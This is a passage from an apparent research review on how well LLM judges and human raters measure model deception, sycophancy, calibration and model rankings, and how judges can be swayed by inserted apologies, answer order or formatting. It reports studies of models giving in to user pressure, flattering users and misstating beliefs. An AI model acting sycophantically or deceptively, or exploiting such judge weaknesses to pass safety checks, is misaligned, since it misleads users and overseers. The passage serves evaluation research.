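The human labels confirm that the judge interprets replies correctly, but not that the model's neutral answers match what it believed under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. MASK would then count a lie even though the model said what it now believed. They also doubt that a model told to play a deceptive character is trying to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues anticipated both problems and excluded prompts that present new evidence or obvious fiction, but Smith and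 colleagues consider some of the remaining examples ambiguous.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing a model in closely related scenarios. If a model misstates a figure only when its reader can't check it, that is better evidence of deception than the misstatement alone. A rater who sees only one transcript doesn't have this evidence.

### Confidence

Calibration scores combine a confidence $p_i$ for each answer with a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

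$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Mistakes in the labels carry over to both measures. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, its calibration error is zero. But a grader as strict as M-Prometheus was on the Hindi responses would mark only about 66 right, and the model would look overconfident by 14 percentage points.

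Most answers express confidence in words such as "probably", not numbers, so researchers also need to know how people read those words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked ten crowdworkers per language to give a lower and an upper bound for how likely the model seemed to think its answer was correct. The study dropped raters who gave very low bounds to expressions of certainty or very high ones to expressions of doubt, which left seven for Hindi and ten for English. Some of the remaining raters still gave ranges that didn't overlap, so assigning one number to "probably" misrepresents how some readers understand it.

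*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a classifier of expressed certainty that was almost as accurate as a human annotator. Human annotators agreed with the majority label 79% to 93% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the annotators whose labels best matched their own on 15 examples. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier applies the researchers' scheme, and weaker evidence that its labels match how an ordinary user would interpret hedges.

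A judge's instructions can also score answers differently from how people would ordinarily read them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) validated a judge of decisiveness against human ratings of assertiveness. The judge's prompt assigns the maximum score to answers that avoid the question, though few people would call such answers assertive. Validating the judge only on ordinary statements and hedges would not reveal this difference.

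### Judges of yielding to pressure

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't justify it. Researchers often test for it by having a simulated user reject a model's answer, then asking a judge whether the model gave in. A rater can see whether the answer changed, but must also know who was right to decide whether it should have.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies to such challenges from 14 models. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each reply maintained, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, instead used philosophical arguments, such as that a model without a persistent self has no reason to stand by a commitment to avoid harm. GPT-4o judged whether the model held its position, gave in partly or gave in fully.

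| What people and the judge labeled | Kappa, two people | Kappa, judge and one person |
|---|---|---|
| Alnasser and colleagues: claim maintained, softened, dropped or replaced | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Alnasser and colleagues: claim kept or abandoned | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Alnasser and colleagues: explicit apology or none | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Au and Noronha: position held or at least partly given up | 0.395 | 0.405–0.469 |

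In every row, the judge agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. Both papers take this as a sign that the labels are ambiguous rather than that the judge is at fault. That is plausible, but when people barely agree, matching them is a low standard. In Au and Noronha's study, two people gave the same two-way label 70% of the time. Suppose each errs at the same rate $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

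$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.70,$$

which gives an error rate of about 18%. A judge that also agrees with each person 70% of the time would, under the same assumptions, be wrong on 18% of items. A judge that was never wrong would agree with each person 82% of the time. "As good as humans" here means as unreliable as one person working alone.

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from 30 items. With sampling error alone, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. On all 152 items with human labels, the judge's kappa with a person was 0.514.

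Equal kappas also don't show that the judge and the people find the same items hard. Alnasser and colleagues had two experts label 100 replies, and the experts chose the same one of the four labels for 69 of them. These should be the clear cases, but the judge matched the experts on only 31 of them (45%), compared with 71% agreement with the first expert on the full sample of 320. So the judge must have made mistakes on replies that people found clear. When the researchers merged the four labels into "kept" and "abandoned", the judge matched 85% of the cases on which the experts agreed. The finding that models kept some form of their claim in 83% of replies is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that they softened it in 18%.

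Au and Noronha's results depend even more on the uncertain category, partial capitulation, which their headline measure counts as giving in. By that measure, Ministral 8B gave in on 86.7% of items, but it gave in fully on only 12.2%. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 45.6% and 2.2%. Most disagreements between people and the judge were about whether a reply was partial capitulation or belonged in an adjacent category on the scale.

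A judge's errors can also run in one direction, and averaging over a whole benchmark would not remove them. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.63 on whether a response was correct. The judge had a kappa of 0.70 with their majority, but this comparison favors the judge because a majority label contains less noise than one person's. The judge differed from the majority on 6 of 35 responses, almost always by rejecting a response that the majority accepted.

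Agreement is even harder to reach on finer scales. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, withdrew a kappa of 0.71 reported in an earlier version. Its raters, who were not independent of the author, agreed at 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic, but at only 0.21 on how severe it was from 1 to 5, which is the audit's main subject. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead divided sycophancy into parts. Three annotators with a written rubric reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on the final classification of 48 conversations, but 0.46 on whether the user had given any cue for the model to follow.

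Automatic grades match human ratings more often when the grader first has to establish whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader that labels each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, then classifies the reply. It flags a reply for agreeing with the user only where the claim called for correction. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 replies. Three of the study's authors labeled the replies and settled their labels after discussing conflicts, so independent raters would probably agree less.

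### Ratings that reward untruthful answers

All of these checks assume that the human labels are sound, but several studies have found that raters sometimes reward falsehood.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpful half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that the crowdworker preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised the probability, but no single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

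In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested responses to a user who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a brief, accurate correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive answer, because the correction gave no explanation and the persuasive answer was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Against corrections that explained the error, the persuasive answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, the experiment tests how well people recognize a convincing falsehood and doesn't show whether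 they like being flattered.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the first finding in 2026, using their own grader on three collections of preferences. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was often largest where the user was right. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the results differed by collection. In Chatbot Arena, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points. Sharma's effect is real in some collections, but too small and uneven to support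 a general claim that raters prefer flattery.

Experiments with users also had mixed results. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived warmth peaked at moderate affirmation and in most conditions fell once answers became openly sycophantic.

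*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Human users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions above the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users on 72% of the questions in one test. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a small difference. The users discussed policy opinions or got feedback on emails, so their ratings don't show that people dislike having factual errors corrected.

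Confident wording distorts even labels of factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully labeled a subset themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
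|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found fewer than a third as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough because each is based on at most about 60 answers. If they are right, a perfect fact checker could agree with the crowdworkers on at most 78% of the assertive answers, while a program that never found an error would agree on 98%. Validating against the crowdworkers' labels would therefore favor the program, even though it can't detect errors.

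Overall preference scores give errors little weight as well. In the same study, factual errors lowered a separate group's quality ratings much less than refusals did, and assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Reward models show a related bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), they were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking the correct answer when it expressed uncertainty. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that reward models give hedged statements negative scores, and suggests that this bias comes from human preferences. A model that hedges appropriately can therefore score lower than one that is confident and wrong.

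### Experts with time and sources

For truthfulness, the evidence mostly supports the view that these failures come from hurried amateurs, and that experts with enough time and access to sources would give better labels. Hosking and colleagues found far more errors than their crowdworkers did, and the Berkeley students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes with a search engine caught factual errors that voters had missed.

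Raters also need enough time to use their sources. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, the worker had to read two answers, check both for seven kinds of error and rate their quality. The Berkeley students took longer just to decide which of two answers was better.

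It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from time and how much from expertise. Hosking and colleagues differed from the crowdworkers in both when they labelled the answers, and they also knew what they expected to find. A cleaner test would be to plant known errors in a set of answers, then randomly assign experts and non-experts to short or long time limits, with or without a search engine.

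Expertise helps less when annotators judge whether a model has yielded to pressure. Alnasser and colleagues used expert annotators with a written codebook, but the annotators' kappa was only 0.54 until the researchers merged the categories. More time would not have helped the annotators decide when a model had dropped a claim rather than softened it.

To judge honesty in the strict sense, an expert also needs evidence of what the model represents as true. The model's replies to neutral questions, as used in MASK, would provide some of that evidence. The expert would still have to decide whether pressure in the prompt changed what the model represented as true or only what it said.

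## Agreement on the ranking of whole models

Developers often use a judge to find out which of several models is best, and a judge can do this without getting every verdict right. In Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with single votes from Chatbot Arena (kappa of 0.30). But when it ranked nine models, it put only two of the 36 pairs in a different order from the voters. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, put 15 pairs in a different order.

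### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose models A, B and C always give answers worth 7, 6.5 and 6 points. A noisy judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. A biased judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of only 1 point, but it also adds 0.8 points to every answer from model B. The table shows the average score each judge would give each model, apart from a small sampling error.

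| | True quality | Noisy judge, average of 500 answers | Biased judge, average of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Model C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Single pairs in the right order | | 59% | 67% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The biased judge does better on single pairs, but it ranks the models wrongly. A developer who chose between the two judges by item-level agreement would pick the wrong one for ranking models.

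A judge can also make systematic errors without harming the ranking, if it makes them equally for every model. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this is enough for a correct ranking when answers have only two levels, such as good and bad. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are good, and suppose the judge passes a share $t$ of good answers and $f$ of bad ones. The model's pass rate is then

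$$f + (t - f)\,p,$$

which rises with $p$ as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. The pass rates may be wrong, but the order is right.

This guarantee fails with three or more levels. Suppose a judge's scores average 1 for answers worth 1 point, 1.2 for answers worth 2 and 3 for answers worth 3, whichever model wrote them. A model whose answers are all worth 2 gets an average score of 1.2. A model with 60% of its answers worth 1 and 40% worth 3 gets 1.8, so it ranks higher, even though its true average is 1.8 and the first model's is 2.

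Bias toward particular systems can also come from how developers build them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that systems that use the judge internally will score higher on a leaderboard for agreeing with it. In its web search example, if researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-matching method, BM25 gets a perfect score no matter how many queries they test it on.

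### The claims of 2024

AlpacaEval is one of two benchmarks that made it popular to validate a judge by its ranking of models. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Longer answers tended to win. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the win rates. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could have been chance.

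Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. The abstract of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. The correlations are lower in the paper's comparison of benchmarks on 20 top models, at 0.932 (Spearman) and 0.80 (Kendall). The Kendall figure means that about one pair of models in ten is in the wrong order. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 0.919 on the same models, below its earlier 0.98, probably in part because top models are closer in quality.

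The same comparison shows that a benchmark can put models in roughly the right order without showing that most of the differences between them are real. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.899, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' scores were separate in only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

### Later tests of judges as rankers

The largest comparison, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), tested 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten language models with four kinds of prompt each. The judges scored answers from 63 models to the Arena-Hard prompts. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, produced a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with Arena's, so about one pair of models in twelve was in a different order. Some small reward models did almost as well.

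Judges with higher scores on RewardBench, which tests single pairs, were not always better at ranking models. To find out why, Gera and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward each model. If $w^{J}_{ab}$ is model $a$'s win rate over model $b$ according to the judge, and $w^{H}_{ab}$ the rate according to people, the bias toward $a$ is the average difference over the $m$ models it meets:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} \left( w^{J}_{ab} - w^{H}_{ab} \right).$$

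Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to rank the models less accurately (the correlation between bias variation and ranking quality was −0.56). Many judges also shared biases. They often ranked Athene-70B first, and they gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38th, though people ranked it 27th. Averaging several judges would not remove a bias they share. But the judges and the Arena voters saw answers to different prompts, which may account for some of these differences.

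Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also found that accuracy on single pairs was a poor guide to ranking ability, even when they measured both on the same data. Agreement with Arena also depended on how they combined the scores. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.88 when they turned the scores into wins and losses on each prompt, 0.56 when they averaged them and 0.18 when they took medians. They explain that open models like this one often give most answers nearly the same score, so averages and medians barely separate the models being ranked.

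Two reward models can have similar accuracy on single pairs of answers but differ widely in how well they rank whole models. In *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a public reward model picked the human choice in 65.5% of 200 pairs of answers to questions that need expert knowledge, and Arena's private reward model did so in 71.5%. When the two ranked 18 leading models on such questions, the Spearman correlation with Arena's public ranking was 0.25 for the public reward model and 0.87 for the private one. Arena trained its private model on more than five million human preferences, so the model has probably learned which styles Arena's voters like.

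Han and Kim's November 2026 study is the most direct test, because the judges and the voters saw the same answers. Five judges compared the answers in 4,000 Arena battles. Han and Kim had predicted that the median Kendall correlation with the voters' ranking would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with voters' ranking | Pairs of models in a different order, of 36 |
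|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out battles that voters had called a tie, while the judges declared a tie in 12% to 22% of the remaining battles. Each of those ties counted as a disagreement. But the judges also favored particular developers. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher on average than the voters did. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

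Opus and Sonnet agreed with the voters less than the smaller Haiku did. This doesn't show that the two larger models were worse judges of quality, since voters may reward presentation over correctness.

On specialist tasks, agreement can be even lower. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, found that Spearman correlations between judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less. Changing the judge often changed the ranking of the models.

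### Small samples, outliers and narrow ranges

The sample size for a ranking is the number of models, however many answers each model gives. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n - 3}}.$$

For ten models and a correlation of 0.80, $z$ is 1.10 ± 0.74, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. Han and Kim had the same problem even with 4,000 battles. They had only nine models, so every judge's Kendall correlation was within the range that random errors alone would produce. They found the bias only when they compared scores by developer.

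One very weak model can also inflate a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers among translation systems often led to falsely confident conclusions about how good a metric was. For example, suppose human and automatic scores are unrelated across nine similar models. Adding a tenth model that is six standard deviations below the others' average on both scores raises Pearson's correlation from 0 to 0.78, even though the automatic score still can't rank the other nine. Spearman's correlation rises only to 0.27, because it uses only the models' ranks, not how far behind the tenth model is.

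Correlations also fall when the models are closer in quality. If the true relationship and the size of the errors stay the same while the spread of the models shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

Halving the spread among the models lowers a correlation from 0.70 to 0.44. The same judge can therefore look good on a mix of old and new models and much worse on the current leading ones.

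Gao and colleagues measured this effect by restricting Kendall's correlation to pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. They kept only pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap, so people could still tell the models apart. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation fell by 25 points when the models were about 40 rating points apart, a gap at which people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

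### Pooling and ties

Pooling every answer from every model into one correlation mixes differences between models with differences between answers from the same model. Suppose one model's average is two points higher than another's on both the human and the automatic scale. Within each model, the human and automatic scores each have a standard deviation of one point but are unrelated to each other. The pooled correlation is 0.50, even though the automatic scores can't be used to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones.

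Correlations computed in different ways are not comparable. In their 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge, Liu and colleagues computed correlations within each article for summaries, but across the whole dataset for sentences that describe structured data. A higher correlation on one task would not show that GPT-4 judges that task better.

Kendall's correlation also depends on how researchers treat ties. Gao and colleagues use $\tau_b$, the variant that adjusts for them:

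$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_A)(C + D + T_H)}},$$

where $C$ and $D$ again count the pairs in the same and the opposite order, and $T_A$ and $T_H$ the ties in the automatic and the human ranking. Suppose people rank five models without ties, and a judge orders seven of the ten pairs correctly but ties the other three. Its $\tau_b$ is $7/\sqrt{7 \times 10}$, or 0.84. If it broke the ties at random, its expected correlation would be 0.70. If the researchers left out the tied pairs, it would be 1.00. All three figures describe a judge that can't separate three of the five models.

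### A correlation that rose when one system was dropped

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) checked ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for long research reports with citations. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how fully and relevantly a report answers the question and how well the citations support the report. Five experts compared reports from six systems, three at a time, which produced 600 pairwise judgments. Two experts judged each comparison.

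| Systems included | Kendall correlation, all pairs of reports | Kendall correlation, pairs on which experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The benchmark ranked Elicit, a research assistant, second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suggest this may be because they converted all reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read. If so, leaving Elicit out corrects a flaw in the human ratings. But if the benchmark does overrate Elicit, leaving it out hides the kind of error that averaging can't remove. The researchers noticed the pattern while inspecting the benchmark's disagreements with people, so the higher agreement without Elicit is not an independent test.

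Without Elicit, only five systems remain, which make ten pairs. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the experts' order exactly, so the rank correlation of 1.00 is probably not luck. But swapping two neighboring systems would lower it to 0.80. Even a Pearson correlation of 0.90 across five systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99 by Fisher's formula.

The published rankings also show how much agreement depends on which systems are compared. Kendall's correlation between the experts' final ranking and the benchmark's is 0.47 for all six systems. Leaving out one system at a time gives values from 0.20 (without the best system or without the worst) to 0.80 (without Elicit). The study's own values of 0.40 and 0.70 can't come from single rankings without ties, so they probably reflect ties or averaging. Reporting the full range from 0.20 to 0.80 would be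 more informative than reporting only the highest value.

Replacing the judge with any of five other models, or running the same one again, didn't solve the problem. The correlation for all six systems stayed between 0.40 and 0.53.

### Decisions a ranking can support

An automatic score that ranks models much as people do can help choose between clearly different models similar to those tested. Hwang and colleagues checked how often the benchmark matched the experts' judgments of single pairs of reports. It matched them 83.7% of the time when the reports came from the systems that the experts ranked first and last, but 43.4% of the time when they came from the top two. The experts agreed with each other on the top two systems 55.3% of the time.

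A good judge needs few verdicts to detect a clear difference between two models. In 23 of Han and Kim's pairs of models, voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably identify the voters' choice in 22 of those pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus could not do so in eight pairs, and Luna could not in 16.

A second judge does not reliably catch the first judge's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs with a statistically clear human preference, including the one they both got wrong. When Luna and Haiku had to agree, only eight of the 23 pairs got a conclusion, and seven of those eight conclusions were right. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

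A correct ranking doesn't show that the win rates are correct. Gera and colleagues found that when people chose the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to choose it more than 90% of the time. Overstating the difference in this way can even make the better model easier to identify. In the original AlpacaEval, which had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena, the win rate of a GPT-4 model was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for detail. Length control narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

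Agreement on model rankings is also poor evidence of agreement on single outputs. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the Kendall correlation for single reports was 0.25, and 0.36 where the experts agreed.

When systems have similar scores, Mathur and colleagues recommend comparing them in pairs instead of relying on one overall correlation. Researchers choose how much the automatic score must improve before they accept the improvement as real. They then use human ratings to count how often they accept an improvement that people can't detect and how often they reject one that people can. A higher threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

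## Experiments that change the text and watch the score

Agreement figures are observational, so they show how often a judge and a panel of people reached the same verdicts, but not why. Suppose people label 50 answers safe and 50 harmful, and 40 of the safe answers but only 5 of the harmful ones open with an apology. A program that calls an answer safe whenever it finds the words "I'm sorry" matches the labels on 85 of the 100 answers, for a kappa of 0.70, without assessing harm. A researcher can detect this by adding an apology to a harmful answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

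These experiments change one feature of a text and keep the rest the same. Some edits should not change the verdict, such as swapping the order of two answers, padding one of them, changing its layout or making its tone more polite. Others should change it, such as adding an error or deleting the word "may" from a claim that the evidence only partly supports. An automatic judge has to pass both kinds of test, because one that never changes its verdict would pass every test of the first kind.

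### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. The judges chose the safer answer or declared a tie. One edit added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer that still went on to respond. Other edits added a fake source, added an offer of further help, reworded the answer to make it longer or swapped the order of the pair.

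In the first test, models compared each answer with an edited copy that differed only in whether it contained an apology, so the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. Command R preferred the version without it by 49%. These figures overstate the practical effect, because even a slight preference decides the verdict when nothing else differs.

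The second, more realistic test used pairs of answers from two different models and added the apology to every answer from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, enough to turn a 45% win rate into 60%. The order of the answers mattered even more for some judges, shifting win rates by up to 29 points, while extra length shifted them by at most 2 points.

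The judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less sensitive to the edits. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement rate could therefore have picked one whose judgments change easily when a response includes an apology.

More capable judges tend to be steadier. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be hard for judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from the MiniMax models. The effect of adding a fixed string of harmless padding also fell, from 55% to about 13%. Norman and colleagues measured length bias differently and found almost none in their 21 judges.

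A model can choose the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs. If its accuracy was the same in both orders, it chose the right answer both times in about 30% of pairs and the wrong answer both times in about 38%.

Even blank lines can affect a score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judge Reliability Harness* that four judges were less reliable after changes to spacing and indentation than after paraphrasing on two of the three benchmarks where they tested both. But they edited only ten texts per benchmark, so one changed verdict moves a judge's result by ten percentage points.

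### Juries with shared errors

A jury of several judges can cancel out individual biases. The best of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's juries had three members, two of which favored opposite answer positions. It was much less sensitive to the edits than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. The researchers chose its members partly by their results on the same tests, so it might do worse on new data.

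Voting helps less when the members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people. If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

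independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of this kind could never bring the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The jury matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. On RewardBench the jury scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%, although a developer would need human labels to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair, their verdict differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time. Some of these verdicts may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human raters. But human panels of similar size were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain why the judges' errors overlap.

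Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. Yang and colleagues found that errors in a Qwen3 judge's repeated votes on LLMBar had a correlation of at least 0.94. A formula that assumed independent votes mispredicted the accuracy of such single-model juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a formula that allowed for the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

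Weighting judges' votes better may recover some of the loss. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports that discounting judges with correlated outputs improved accuracy by 9% to 14% over weighted majority voting. The more stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved.

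### Edits that should change the verdict

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers for *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. In 516 of them, only the wording changed. The other 1,884 were made worse, for example by a wrong number or a missing fact, and students checked that each deserved a lower score. On average, the five LLM judges missed more than half of these drops in quality, though they did better with a reference answer.

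Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, present the second kind of edit as untested in earlier work on judges. They overlook the 2024 study, but their edits are smaller and more tightly controlled than the ones in that study. Their judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For the claim "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin", a scope edit makes it cover more cases, such as all river basins, and a strength edit makes it firmer, for example by deleting "may".

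The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model wrote the edits.
2. A model from a second family checked that each edit kept the facts and changed only the intended feature.
3. Three people read both sentences with the evidence and decided which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. They didn't know which sentence was the original.
4. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences.

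On average, any two of the three people agreed on 85% of the items. Chen and colleagues used only the edits that these people's labels confirmed, which were 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. For each judge, they then chose a grade cutoff that left its verdict unchanged on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At these cutoffs, the judges' verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of harmless edits on average but changed on only 31.9% of meaningful ones.

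| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
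| Delete a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

The judges reacted to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven reacted more often to scope edits, though for one judge the difference was only 0.3 points. The two types overlap, since judges noticed missing conditions more often than they noticed a widened population. A different grouping, which the researchers tried after seeing the results, explained the differences between edits somewhat better. The evidence that judges often miss deleted hedges is therefore firmer than the evidence for a general difference between scope and strength edits.

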